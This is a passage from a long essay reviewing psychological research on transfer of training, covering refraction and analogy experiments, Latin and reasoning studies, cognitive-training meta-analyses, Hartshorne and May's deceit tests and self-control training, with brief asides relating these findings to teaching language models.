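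Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder published a more careful version in 1941. Ninety eighth-grade boys, in three groups of 30, fired an air gun at a target under 6 inches of water and then under 2 inches. The target appeared about 3 inches from its true position at the first depth and about 1 inch at the second. One group received no explanation. Group A read a short account of refraction, and group B read the same account plus a sentence on how the displacement grows with depth. The researchers counted the shots each boy took before hitting the target three times in a row.

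| Group | Average shots needed at 6 inches | Average shots needed at 2 inches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Group A | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Group B | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

At the second depth, group B needed 1.4 fewer shots than the boys with no explanation, an effect size of about 0.6. This supports Judd's view that knowing the principle helps, and suggests that a single well-chosen sentence can matter. But the boys with no explanation improved by as many shots as the others, whereas Judd had described such boys as confused by the change. Group B was also ahead from the start. The explanation seems to have made both problems easier, but there is little sign that it increased transfer from the first to the second.

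Judd and Thorndike disagreed less than their followers sometimes supposed, since Thorndike accepted that a general principle could be a shared element. The practical difference was in what a teacher should do. Judd thought that almost any subject could train the mind if the teacher drew out its general principles, and that one taught as a list of separate facts would not. (Developers face a similar choice between showing a language model good conduct and explaining the reasons for it, which a later section takes up.)

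### Knowing a solution and thinking to use it

The boys had just read about refraction and were looking at a target under water, so they could hardly miss that it was relevant. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that something they know applies. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied this step with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would not harm the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

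Gick and Holyoak had students read a story before trying to solve a puzzle about a doctor. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same moment. When Gick and Holyoak told students that the story might help, 76% found the matching solution or part of it, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. In another version, the general sends his troops down the same roads for a parade. Only 49% of students who read that version succeeded, presumably because the general's problem was less like the doctor's.

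In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, and then tried to solve the doctor's problem. Twelve received a hint that one of the stories might help, but were not told which one or how to use it, and 11 of them (92%) solved the problem. Of the 15 who received no hint, only 3 (20%) solved it, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 parts.

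In Perkins and colleagues' terms, these students had the ability but lacked sensitivity to the occasion. The hint led them to use something they already had, much as the word "Wait" did for Tsui's language models. Students who hadn't memorised the irrelevant stories were somewhat more likely to solve the problem without a hint. In a further experiment, 41% of those who read only the fortress story solved it unprompted, and another 35% did so after a hint. Other students tried the doctor's problem both before and after reading the story, but already having the problem in mind did not make them more likely to notice the connection.

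The groups were small, but the pattern has recurred. Pedone (2001) summarises the typical success rates in Gick and Holyoak's work as about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and a further 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made students significantly more likely to succeed.

Students who solved the first problem themselves often failed to solve the second. When Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution, 22 thought of dividing the army. Only 9 of those 22 (41%) went on to solve the doctor's problem, even though the instructions suggested that the first problem might help. Of the other 23 students, only 3 solved the doctor's problem, but the students who thought of dividing the army may simply have been better at solving problems.

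### Rules, examples, or both

A single story gives people little from which to draw a general lesson. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people a rule that applies almost everywhere, the law of large numbers, which states that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. In one test problem, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer results than the old man.

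The researchers assigned 347 adults and high-school students to five groups. One group learned the rule from a four-page explanation and a demonstration, in which the experimenter drew samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. A second read three everyday problems with worked answers that applied the rule. A third received both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes. The fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and the fifth received no training. Everyone then wrote answers to the same problems, 15 of which called for the rule.

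| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those answers that used it well | Answers that used one well, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, calculated before rounding. The product matters because someone could learn to mention sample size everywhere without understanding it, which would raise the first of those two columns and lower the second. Both rose, and people who received the full training gave twice as many good statistical answers as people who received none.

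The worked examples all dealt with things people can measure objectively, such as sports results and the reliability of cars. Yet they helped just as much with problems about chance, like Keith's, and about personal impressions, such as which of two colleges a student would enjoy more. This is hard to explain if people learn only rules for particular subjects. Fong and colleagues think the training carried over because people already have a rough, intuitive version of the law, which brief training can sharpen and extend. If so, the result may not apply to lessons for which people have no such starting point.

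The instructions after training also said that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint like Gick and Holyoak's. The definition alone did almost nothing, so a reminder of the law cannot by itself explain the gains. But every trained group in this experiment got the hint, so the training may not have worked by itself either.

### The dispute over what counts as transfer

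In *The Case for the Prosecution*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman (1993) argued that transfer is rare, and that most experiments that seem to find it either used very similar tasks or told people what to do. On this view, a student who uses the fortress story after a hint has followed an instruction, so the fair measure of transfer is the 20% who succeeded without a hint, not the 92% who succeeded with one. Detterman advised teachers to teach people directly what they need to know, rather than teach something else and hope they work out the rest.

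People sometimes apply a story's solution to a new problem without being prompted, but not reliably. In the experiment without irrelevant stories, 41% of students solved the doctor's problem unprompted, compared with about 10% of people given no story. Those students had read the story only minutes earlier, and might well have done worse a month later.

Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, replied that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. They called the standard method sequestered problem solving because people work on a new problem alone, like sequestered jurors, and can't look anything up, get feedback or try again. Bransford and Schwartz proposed testing instead how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new. In one of their examples, some students analysed data from psychology experiments while others summarised a text about the same experiments,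 and both groups then heard the same lecture. The students who had analysed the data were later better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Others who analysed the data but heard no lecture did poorly, so a test without the lecture would have missed the benefit.

Thorndike and Woodworth themselves noted that they had measured people's ability on a single test, and that training might leave that ability unchanged but still help people improve faster afterwards. Hendrickson and Schroeder came closer to what Bransford and Schwartz wanted, because they counted how many shots each boy needed to learn the new depth.

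The two sides are partly asking about different things. Preparation for learning is a reasonable measure of a capacity, since people using a skill usually have some help or a chance to correct themselves. But it is a poor measure of a disposition, because someone may learn quickly how to check a bill and still never do it unprompted. So for dispositions, Detterman was right to insist on tests without hints.

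In another experiment, Fong and colleagues questioned students from a statistics course in a seemingly unrelated telephone survey about sport, and concluded that the benefits of training may extend beyond the setting in which people learn. But these students had taken a course lasting months, not a 25-minute session. *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (Fong and Nisbett, 1991) examined how long the effects of brief training last. Immediately after studying examples from one subject, people did equally well on problems from that subject and from another. Two weeks later they did as well as before on the trained subject but worse on the other, though they still did better there than untrained people. Testing only on the day of training would have overstated how general the effect was.

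Short experiments can show whether people can apply a lesson to new material, and whether they need a reminder to do so. They reveal little about whether people will keep applying it when doing so has drawbacks, because participants had no reason not to apply it. None of them lost money or annoyed a friend by thinking statistically, for example. A failure to find transfer after a few hours of marking verbs also cannot rule out an effect from years of study, which is what the defenders of formal discipline had promised. To test that claim, researchers had to follow pupils through real courses, as Thorndike did in a large study of schools published in 1924.

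## School comparisons and trials of programmes meant to train the mind

### What high-school pupils studied and how much they gained

In a 1924 study, Thorndike tested whether some school subjects train the mind better than others. More than 8,000 American high-school pupils took a reasoning test and a similar one a year later. Thorndike compared the gains of pupils whose courses differed in only one subject. If pupils who took Latin gained more than pupils who took cooking, the difference was an estimate of what Latin had added. A second study in 1925–26 covered about 5,000 more pupils.

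| Subjects | Gain, 1922–23 | Gain, 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | 0.27 | 5.50 | 2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | 2.64 | 2.77 | 2.71 |
| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Physical training | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Latin, French | 1.64 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
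| Biology, botany, agriculture and similar | −0.90 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

The figures are test points relative to a common baseline, so a negative figure doesn't mean that pupils got worse. Mathematics ranked highest, but Latin and French did no better than physical training. The ranking is not very reliable, even with thousands of pupils. The figure for civics and related subjects rose by 5.23 points between the two studies, more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the table.

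A pupil's ability at the start of the year mattered far more than the choice of subjects. Thorndike suggested that a psychologist from Mars who had never heard of mental discipline, and who looked at what predicted the gains, might dismiss school subjects as unimportant but would be sure that the pupils who began with the most ability gained the most.

This also explained why people had believed that Latin trained the mind. Able pupils used to study Latin and Greek, so those subjects seemed to produce good thinkers. By the 1920s able pupils were studying physics and trigonometry, which then seemed to do the same. Thorndike thought that if able pupils all switched to dramatic art, it would seem to train the mind too.

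Researchers call this a *selection effect*, a difference between groups caused by who joined them rather than what they did there. Suppose every pupil's score rises by a tenth in a year, whatever they study. Pupils who start at 120 gain 12 points, and pupils who start at 100 gain 10. If the stronger pupils choose physics and the weaker ones choose cooking, physics will appear to add 2 points even though it adds nothing. Measuring gains instead of final scores doesn't remove the problem, because gains also depend on starting ability.

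Thorndike tried to allow for starting ability and still found some differences between school subjects. He accepted that the differences might be real and deserve some weight in planning a curriculum, but he thought schools should judge a subject mostly by the particular knowledge, habits and interests it can be shown to produce.

Reasoning tests measure a capacity, but defenders of formal discipline such as Payne had also promised good habits. Two early studies examined one such habit, neatness. In 1905 Squire found that pupils who had learned to write neat arithmetic papers did not write neater papers in language or spelling. Repeated displays of neatness in arithmetic were apparently not enough to instill a general habit of neatness. In 1908 Ruediger studied classes in which teachers presented neatness as an ideal while teaching one subject, and reported that it seemed to carry over to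 other subjects to some extent. Thorndike's theory of identical elements is consistent with both results, since every written subject can share the idea that work should be neat.

### Latin as training for reasoning and for Spanish

People continued to argue for teaching Latin after Thorndike's study. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1982 article in *The New York Times* that urged high schools to teach Latin and Greek routinely. Students who had taken these languages scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college admission test. But students who choose Latin are probably brighter on average than those who don't, and schools that offer it probably have higher academic standards.

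A researcher can check for this by testing pupils before they start. Haag and Stern's *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (2003) describes their earlier study of 208 pupils at ten academic secondary schools in and around Nuremberg, Germany. At about age ten, 115 began Latin as their first foreign language and 93 began English. Before the lessons started, the two groups had similar IQs and similar grades in German and mathematics. Two years later, they still had similar IQs and did equally well in mathematics.

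By the end of the fourth year, some pupils had studied Latin for four years, some for two and some not at all. Haag and Stern found no significant differences in deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning or understanding of texts. But pupils with four years of Latin were better at spotting grammar mistakes in a German text and at joining short German sentences into complex ones. Translating Latin requires constant attention to grammar, so this looks like near transfer. Only 26 pupils had taken no Latin by then, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit to reasoning.

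Haag and Stern then tested a more modest claim, that Latin prepares people to learn the languages descended from it. They studied 50 German women in a beginners' Spanish course at university. Half had learned Latin at school and half had learned French. The two groups had similar verbal intelligence, had done about equally well in their school language, and spent similar amounts of time on homework. After 15 weekly lessons, all the women translated a 150-word German text into Spanish.

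The women who had learned French averaged 4.04 grammar errors, and those who had learned Latin averaged 5.88, an effect size of about 0.7. The Latin group also made more vocabulary errors (3.72 compared with 2.88), but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

The kinds of error suggest a reason. Latin shows how words are related mainly through their endings, while French and Spanish rely more on small words such as *de*. Women from the Latin group sometimes wrote *cerca la estación* for "near the station", leaving out the *de* that Spanish requires, which nobody in the French group did. The Latin group also more often invented verb forms, some with Latin endings, such as *ellos erant* for *ellos eran* ("they were"). The groups were almost equal on errors with no obvious source in Latin, such as getting a noun's gender wrong.

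The study had no group that had learned neither language, so Latin may still have been better preparation than nothing. But the missing prepositions are good evidence that a well-practised habit can cause errors in a similar task with different rules.

### What graduate students learn about reasoning

Thorndike and Haag and Stern looked for better reasoning in general. Lehman and colleagues instead predicted which kinds of reasoning each subject would improve, from the rules it teaches. They tested graduate students at the University of Michigan on three kinds of problem:

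- Statistical problems, such as judging how far to trust a small sample.
- Problems about *confounded variables*, where two possible causes occur together. The SAT scores of Latin students are an example, since taking Latin goes with being a stronger student.
- Problems in conditional logic, which involve rules of the form "if p, then q".

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that tests conditional logic. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back", you must turn over A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Few people get this right, yet most can easily check a rule that receipts for more than $20 must have a signature on the back, which has the same logical form.

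Lehman and colleagues expected psychology and medicine to improve all three kinds of reasoning, law to improve only conditional logic, and chemistry to do little for any of them. Psychology and medicine deal with causes that raise the chance of an effect without guaranteeing it, so their students have to learn about samples and control groups. Lawyers rarely need statistics, but they often work with permissions and obligations, such as "if you want to do this, you must first do that". Chemistry deals mostly with causes that always have the same effect.

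The results fitted these predictions. Training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning about statistics and confounded variables, and training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about conditional logic. Chemistry training had no effect on any of these three kinds of reasoning.

Selection is a less convincing explanation here than for Latin. Lehman and colleagues compared first-year students with third-year students, and also retested the first-year students at the start of their third year. Nearly everyone took part initially, including 127 of 133 medical students and 25 of 27 psychology students, and few dropped out except in chemistry. People who choose psychology might have become better at statistics anyway, but it is harder to explain in this way why future lawyers improved only at conditional logic.

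Lehman and colleagues concluded that a version of formal discipline is correct, because people can learn abstract rules in one field and use them in everyday life. This version is much narrower than the old doctrine, by which chemistry, as a hard subject, should have strengthened reasoning as much as law does. They also cite experiments by Cheng and others in which even a whole university course in logic did not improve performance on Wason's puzzle, while a brief lesson on the idea of an obligation did.

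*Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) concluded that even brief formal training in rules of reasoning may improve how people reason about everyday life. However, a person may reason well on a written problem without doing so elsewhere. In later experiments on teaching the law of large numbers, training improved the reasons people gave more than it improved their judgments. Trained people stopped favouring arguments that suited their own beliefs when they had to justify their judgments in writing, but their beliefs still swayed them when they only had to give a quick rating of an argument's strength.

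### Trials of cognitive training

Researchers can reduce selection effects by deciding who receives the training, ideally at random. In an early example from 1911, Sleight divided 84 girls aged about 12 into four similar groups. Three groups each spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, numerical tables or the content of prose passages, and the fourth had no training. On ten memory tests, the trained groups finished an average of 5, 9 and 10 points ahead of the untrained group. Familiarity with the tests alone had raised scores by about 52 points, so without the untrained group, the training would have seemed several times more effective than it was.

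Interest in such programmes returned in the 2000s, when some psychologists reported that computer exercises could raise general intelligence. Many of these exercises train *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, letters appear one at a time and the player presses a key whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. Working memory is closely related to reasoning ability, so strengthening it might improve reasoning in general.

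Most trials of these programmes are too small to settle the question on their own. A meta-analysis combines many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, which covered 1,555 results from 21,968 participants. They included only studies that tested people before and after training, had a control group and measured performance directly rather than through self-ratings.

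Sala and colleagues looked separately at trials with active controls, who did tasks such as searching for shapes or practising an easy version of the memory exercise. They also corrected for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more often than negative ones.

This bias is especially dangerous in small trials, and the typical trial had about 20 people in each group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 175 people in each group. A small trial of a weak programme therefore gets a clear positive result mainly when chance exaggerates the benefit, and trials with such results are the most likely to be published.

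The table gives the average effect sizes. Exergames are computer games that combine mental tasks with physical exercise.

| Programme | All trials | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias | Groups compared with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near transfer** | | | | |
| Working memory, all ages | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 62 |
| **Far transfer** | | | | |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 |
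| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 4 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 18 |
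| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 8 |
| All programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 134 |

Music lessons had the largest apparent far transfer, at 0.19, but almost all of it disappeared in comparisons with active controls. Only three chess groups had an active control, so there is much less evidence on chess than on working memory.

Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". The evidence is strong that the average effect is close to zero, but weaker that the effect of every programme is exactly zero. Methods of correcting for publication bias often disagree, and when the main test found no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. For action video games, for example, they used −0.01 from estimates that ranged from −0.43 to −0.01. This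 rule makes the programmes look more alike than they may be, but it can't explain the near-zero average, which was already down to 0.04 before this correction.

People who train on one memory exercise do better on other memory tests, but Sala and colleagues suspect that the training teaches them how to do such tests without improving their memory. If their working memory had improved, their reasoning should have improved too, since it draws on working memory.

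### How the benefit fades with distance

*Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (2019), by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues from the same group, combined 43 studies with 2,140 participants whose average age was at least 60. The effect was 0.877 on the exercises participants had practised, 0.274 on other memory tests and 0.121 on tests of reasoning, speed, language and similar abilities. On a test scored like an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15, these effects would amount to gains of about 13, 4 and 2 points.

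The benefit also shrank as the memory tests became less like the practised exercise. It was 0.345 on variants of the exercise, such as the same task with positions instead of letters, 0.225 on other common tests of short-term and working memory, and 0.191 on tasks such as recalling a list of words. This is roughly what the theory of identical elements predicts, since each group of tests shares less with the practised exercise than the one before.

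The far-transfer effect averaged 0.121, but it was 0.262 in comparisons with people who did nothing demanding and −0.008 in comparisons with active controls. At least some of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from taking part in a study and expecting to improve, rather than from exercising working memory.

After correction for publication bias, younger adults improved on the practised exercises by an effect size of about 0.82, compared with about 0.5 for older adults. Near and far transfer were about the same size in both groups, although the younger adults should have gained more on other tasks if the exercises strengthened a general capacity.

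### The defence of cognitive training

Supporters of cognitive training object to combining such different programmes. In 2019 Green and 47 other researchers argued that each kind of training differs from the others in some way and so will have its own pattern of effects. On this view, an average over chess, music and memory exercises is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Some individual programmes also have better results. In meta-analyses, Au and colleagues (2015) estimated the effect of the letter-matching exercise on reasoning at 0.24, and Bediou and colleagues (2018) estimated the overall cognitive effect of action video games at 0.34.

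Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, reply that differences between programmes should be tested, not assumed. They borrow an example from the statisticians Schmidt and Hunter, who simulated 30 studies of whether people who like their jobs are more committed to their employers. A computer generated all 30 results from a single true correlation of 0.33, with about 40 people in a typical study. Chance alone made the correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, with 19 of the 30 statistically significant. It also made the link seem stronger in large organisations than in small ones, a difference for which it is easy to think of reasons.

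Gobet and Sala find the same in cognitive training. Results on far transfer vary between trials by about as much as chance alone would produce. Sala and colleagues question the more favourable meta-analyses. They report that the benefit of the letter-matching exercise disappears in comparisons with active controls, and that the pattern of results for action video games suggests substantial publication bias.

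However, active controls can also hide a real benefit. If the control group practises an easier version of the same memory exercise and this also helps, the comparison subtracts part of the training's benefit. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because an effect of 0.24 on near transfer remained in the same kind of comparison, and it should have been much smaller if the controls were cancelling out real gains.

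Benefits might also take time to appear. In the studies of older adults that tested people again later, far transfer was 0.241, twice the figure immediately after training. But only 13 of 38 studies reported results from a later test, and Sala and colleagues think researchers may have been more likely to run one when the first results were promising.

The supporters' best remaining argument is probably that most programmes are too short, since they last only a few weeks or months. Sala and colleagues accept that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general ability. Even so, anyone who recommends a particular programme should be able to point to a benefit that recurs in large trials with active controls.

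### Programming and critical thinking

Learning to program has a better record. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 539 results from 105 studies. The average effect was 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer. The far-transfer effect was four times the uncorrected average in Sala and colleagues' analysis. Students gained most in creative thinking, mathematics and the ability to monitor their own thinking, and least in literacy and general school achievement.

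The two problems with cognitive training appear here too. Effects were larger in studies whose control groups received no alternative teaching, and in published studies than in unpublished ones. Some of the 0.47 therefore probably does not come from programming itself. But some of it could plausibly be real, because programming involves dividing a problem into parts and working out why a solution failed, which are also useful in mathematics. This kind of "far" transfer may be a smaller step than transfer from a memory exercise to an intelligence test.

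Courses in critical thinking aim directly at the general skill. Abrami and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, combined 341 results from studies that used standardised tests and found an average effect of 0.30. The teaching method mattered, and students benefited from discussion, work on realistic problems, and individual mentoring. All of these require students to produce their own reasoning and give someone a chance to respond to it, which is close to what Ryle meant by training as opposed to drill.

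This is consistent with the results for working memory. Students in these courses practise judging arguments and are then tested on judging arguments, which is more like going from one memory test to another than from a memory test to a reasoning test.

Abrami and colleagues also reported an effect on critical-thinking dispositions, such as open-mindedness and the desire to be well informed. It was a little over 0.2, somewhat smaller than the effect on skills. Among the results from schools and training programmes, this one seems to bear most directly on whether teaching can instill a disposition, but it depends on a weak kind of measurement.

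Researchers usually measure these dispositions with questionnaires in which students rate their agreement with statements about themselves. Suppose one statement is "I look for evidence against my own opinions". A student who has just spent a term hearing that good thinkers do this will know which answer is admirable. The student might agree more strongly because they now look for such evidence, because they have come to think of themselves as that sort of person, or because they want to make a good impression, which is the feigning Ennis warned about.

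A more convincing test would take place in a different class, some weeks after the course. Students would have a limited time to read about an opinion they like, and the researcher could count how many chose to open an article that argued against it.

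## Studies of training honesty, self-control and other traits in people

People can flatter themselves on a questionnaire about honesty at least as easily as on one about open-mindedness. In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May avoided this problem by giving schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and recording what they did.

### Children who thought nobody was watching

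Hartshorne and May tested about 11,000 children, mostly aged 8 to 16. They published their results in the three volumes of *Studies in the Nature of Character*. The first was *Studies in deceit* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928).

In one test, children sat an exam, and the researchers secretly copied their answers. They then returned the papers with an answer key, asked the children to mark their own work, and compared the two versions to see who had changed an answer. In another test, children had to put dots inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a child who succeeded too often had almost certainly peeked. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles with a coin inside and checked whether the coin came back. To test for lying, they asked children who were already known to have cheated or not whether they had cheated earlier.

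According to *Cheater Children*, a Time report on a talk by May, 3% of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school cheated even when teachers watched them closely, and more cheated when the teacher left the room or stopped paying attention. Tests like these work only if the children don't suspect they are being tested, which is also a difficulty in testing language models.

Children who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely to cheat on another, which suggests that honesty is not a single trait. Correlations between different kinds of test averaged between 0.2 and 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.7 or more between two versions of the same test, such as copying from an answer key on two occasions. A child who had copied once would probably copy again, but might well keep their eyes shut in the circles test and return the coin.

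Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of specific habits, and that children behave consistently only to the extent that situations resemble each other. This is close to Thorndike's theory of identical elements. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) compared children's moral standards with their behaviour, and the wider project found that what children knew about right and wrong did not predict well what they did.

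Hartshorne and May also compared cheating among children who did and did not belong to Sunday schools and youth organisations, which promised to build character. Children enrolled in Sunday school cheated somewhat less than others, but those who attended regularly were no more honest than those who seldom came. Members of organisations that taught honesty generally cheated about as much as non-members. In one organisation, the children who had belonged longest and reached the highest ranks cheated more.

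Selection effects could have masked some benefit, since parents may have enrolled children whose behaviour worried them. But a large effect is hard to reconcile with these results, because it should have made regular attenders noticeably more honest than occasional ones.

### How averaging changes the answer

Later researchers thought that Hartshorne and May had overstated their conclusions. Burton (1963), in *Generality of honesty reconsidered*, set aside the less reliable tests and looked for a single factor behind scores on the rest. The largest factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation, depending on the analysis. If six tests had nothing in common, the largest factor would account for only about 17%. Burton concluded that children do differ in a general tendency to resist temptation, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that children can't be sorted into honest and dishonest groups.

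Weak correlations between single tests can conceal a general tendency. Suppose any two tests have a correlation of *r*, and a researcher gives each child two different sets of *k* tests and averages the scores within each set. A standard formula gives the correlation between the two averages:

expected correlation = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.25, close to what Hartshorne and May found, the formula gives these results:

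| Tests in each set | Expected correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

A child might peek in one test because the game is dull and return a coin in another because a friend is nearby. Such influences push scores in different directions and largely cancel out in an average, while a general tendency pushes them all the same way. So an average over ten tests is a fairly good guide to the average over ten more, even though one test is a poor guide to what a child will do on the next. Hartshorne and May were mostly describing the weak link between single tests, and Burton the consistency of the averages.

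A researcher needs many tests of different kinds to find out whether a lesson has made children more honest. Suppose a lesson stops children from copying out of answer keys and changes nothing else. If eight of ten tests involve answer keys, the children's average score will rise sharply, and the lesson will seem to have made them more honest in general.

### Self-control as a muscle

The strength model, associated with the psychologist Roy Baumeister, treats self-control as a capacity that works like a muscle. Dieting, concentrating and keeping one's temper all draw on it, so exercising it in one area should help in all the others, which is the idea of formal discipline applied to the will.

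In a typical experiment, people spend two weeks using their non-dominant hand to brush their teeth or move a computer mouse, or avoiding common slang words. Researchers then measure something unrelated, such as whether the participants manage to quit smoking or how aggressively they behave in a laboratory task.

In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined nine published studies of self-control training and found an average effect size of 1.07, which would be unusually large for any training programme. But three of the nine had very large effects and unclear methods. *Does self-control training improve self-control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) combined 33 studies, ten of them unpublished. It included only experiments that assigned people at random and measured self-control in a different area from the training, almost always at least a day after the training ended. The average effect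 was 0.30. Correcting for publication bias and the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on the method.

Even the lowest of these figures is larger than the near-zero far transfer that Sala and colleagues found for cognitive training. However, effects tended to be larger when the control group did nothing, and when proponents of the strength model had helped write the study. Friese and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that repeatedly overriding habits caused the improvement. The exercises may also work by reminding people that they are supposed to be improving their self-control, as brushing your teeth with the wrong hand does twice a day.

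Some careful trials of self-control training have found little or no effect. *Does self-control improve with practice?* (Miles, Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) tested a six-week programme against active and inactive control groups and found no improvement on any measure of self-control. *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?* reported that adding its own results would have lowered the already small estimates from recent meta-analyses.

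The best evidence on children comes from *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains* (Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024). For eight weeks, 235 children aged 6 to 13 played computer games. One group had to hold back a response whenever a stop signal appeared. The control group played the same games but responded to the signal. The trained children's success at stopping rose from 56% to 62%, while the control group's went from 56% to 54%, and improvements on closely related measures were still present a year later. But the trained children did not improve more than the control group in patience, generosity, schoolwork, reasoning, creativity or mental health.

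The training did slow the children's average response to an ordinary "go" signal, from about 590 milliseconds to 650, while the control group sped up from 580 to 545. The trained children also slowed down on other computer tests of control. They may have learned to hesitate on these kinds of tasks without gaining self-control in the rest of their lives.

Before training, the children with better self-control had also done better at school and more often chosen to wait for a larger reward. Such correlations make self-control attractive to train, but they don't guarantee that improving it would also improve children's schoolwork or their willingness to wait.

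Teaching people what to do when tempted may work better than practice alone. A child can learn, for example, to think about the shape of a sweet instead of its taste. Friese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Piquero and others of programmes that taught such skills to children and adolescents, which found effects of 0.32 on self-control and 0.27 on delinquency. People may carry over a method rather than a stronger faculty, as the clergyman did when he learned to memorise sermons by their structure.

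### Acting out a trait

Using the non-dominant hand is a strange way to practise self-control. Other researchers have asked people to act as someone with the desired trait would, which is closer to Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just acts.

In an experiment by Seth Margolis and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2020), more than 100 students spent one week acting extraverted, by being talkative, assertive and spontaneous, and another week acting introverted. They reported greater well-being after the extraverted week and less after the introverted one. Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with an active control group that was also told how to act. Acting extraverted made people feel more positive on average, but participants who were introverted to begin with gained less, reported more tiredness and negative feeling, and felt less authentic.

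Both experiments show that people can display extraversion on request for a week and that doing so affects how they feel, but neither shows that anyone became more extraverted. The introverts' tiredness suggests that displaying extraversion remained an effort for some people.

Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing lasting change by following students for 15 weeks as they tried to change traits of their own choosing. Each week the students could accept small challenges. A student who wanted to be more extraverted, for example, could accept the challenge of saying hello to a cashier. Those who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them predicted no such change.

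This fits Aristotle's complaint about patients who listen to the doctor but ignore the orders. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because the researchers did not decide who would complete the challenges. Students who were already becoming more outgoing may have found it easier to greet cashiers, in which case the change caused the practice. Scientific American's *How to build self-control, according to psychologists* describes research with the same problem. People chose a habit, such as eating fruit at breakfast, and those who practised it more often improved more in self-discipline.

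The students also rated their own personalities. Even if those ratings were accurate for the term, they don't show whether anyone kept talking to strangers after the weekly challenges stopped.

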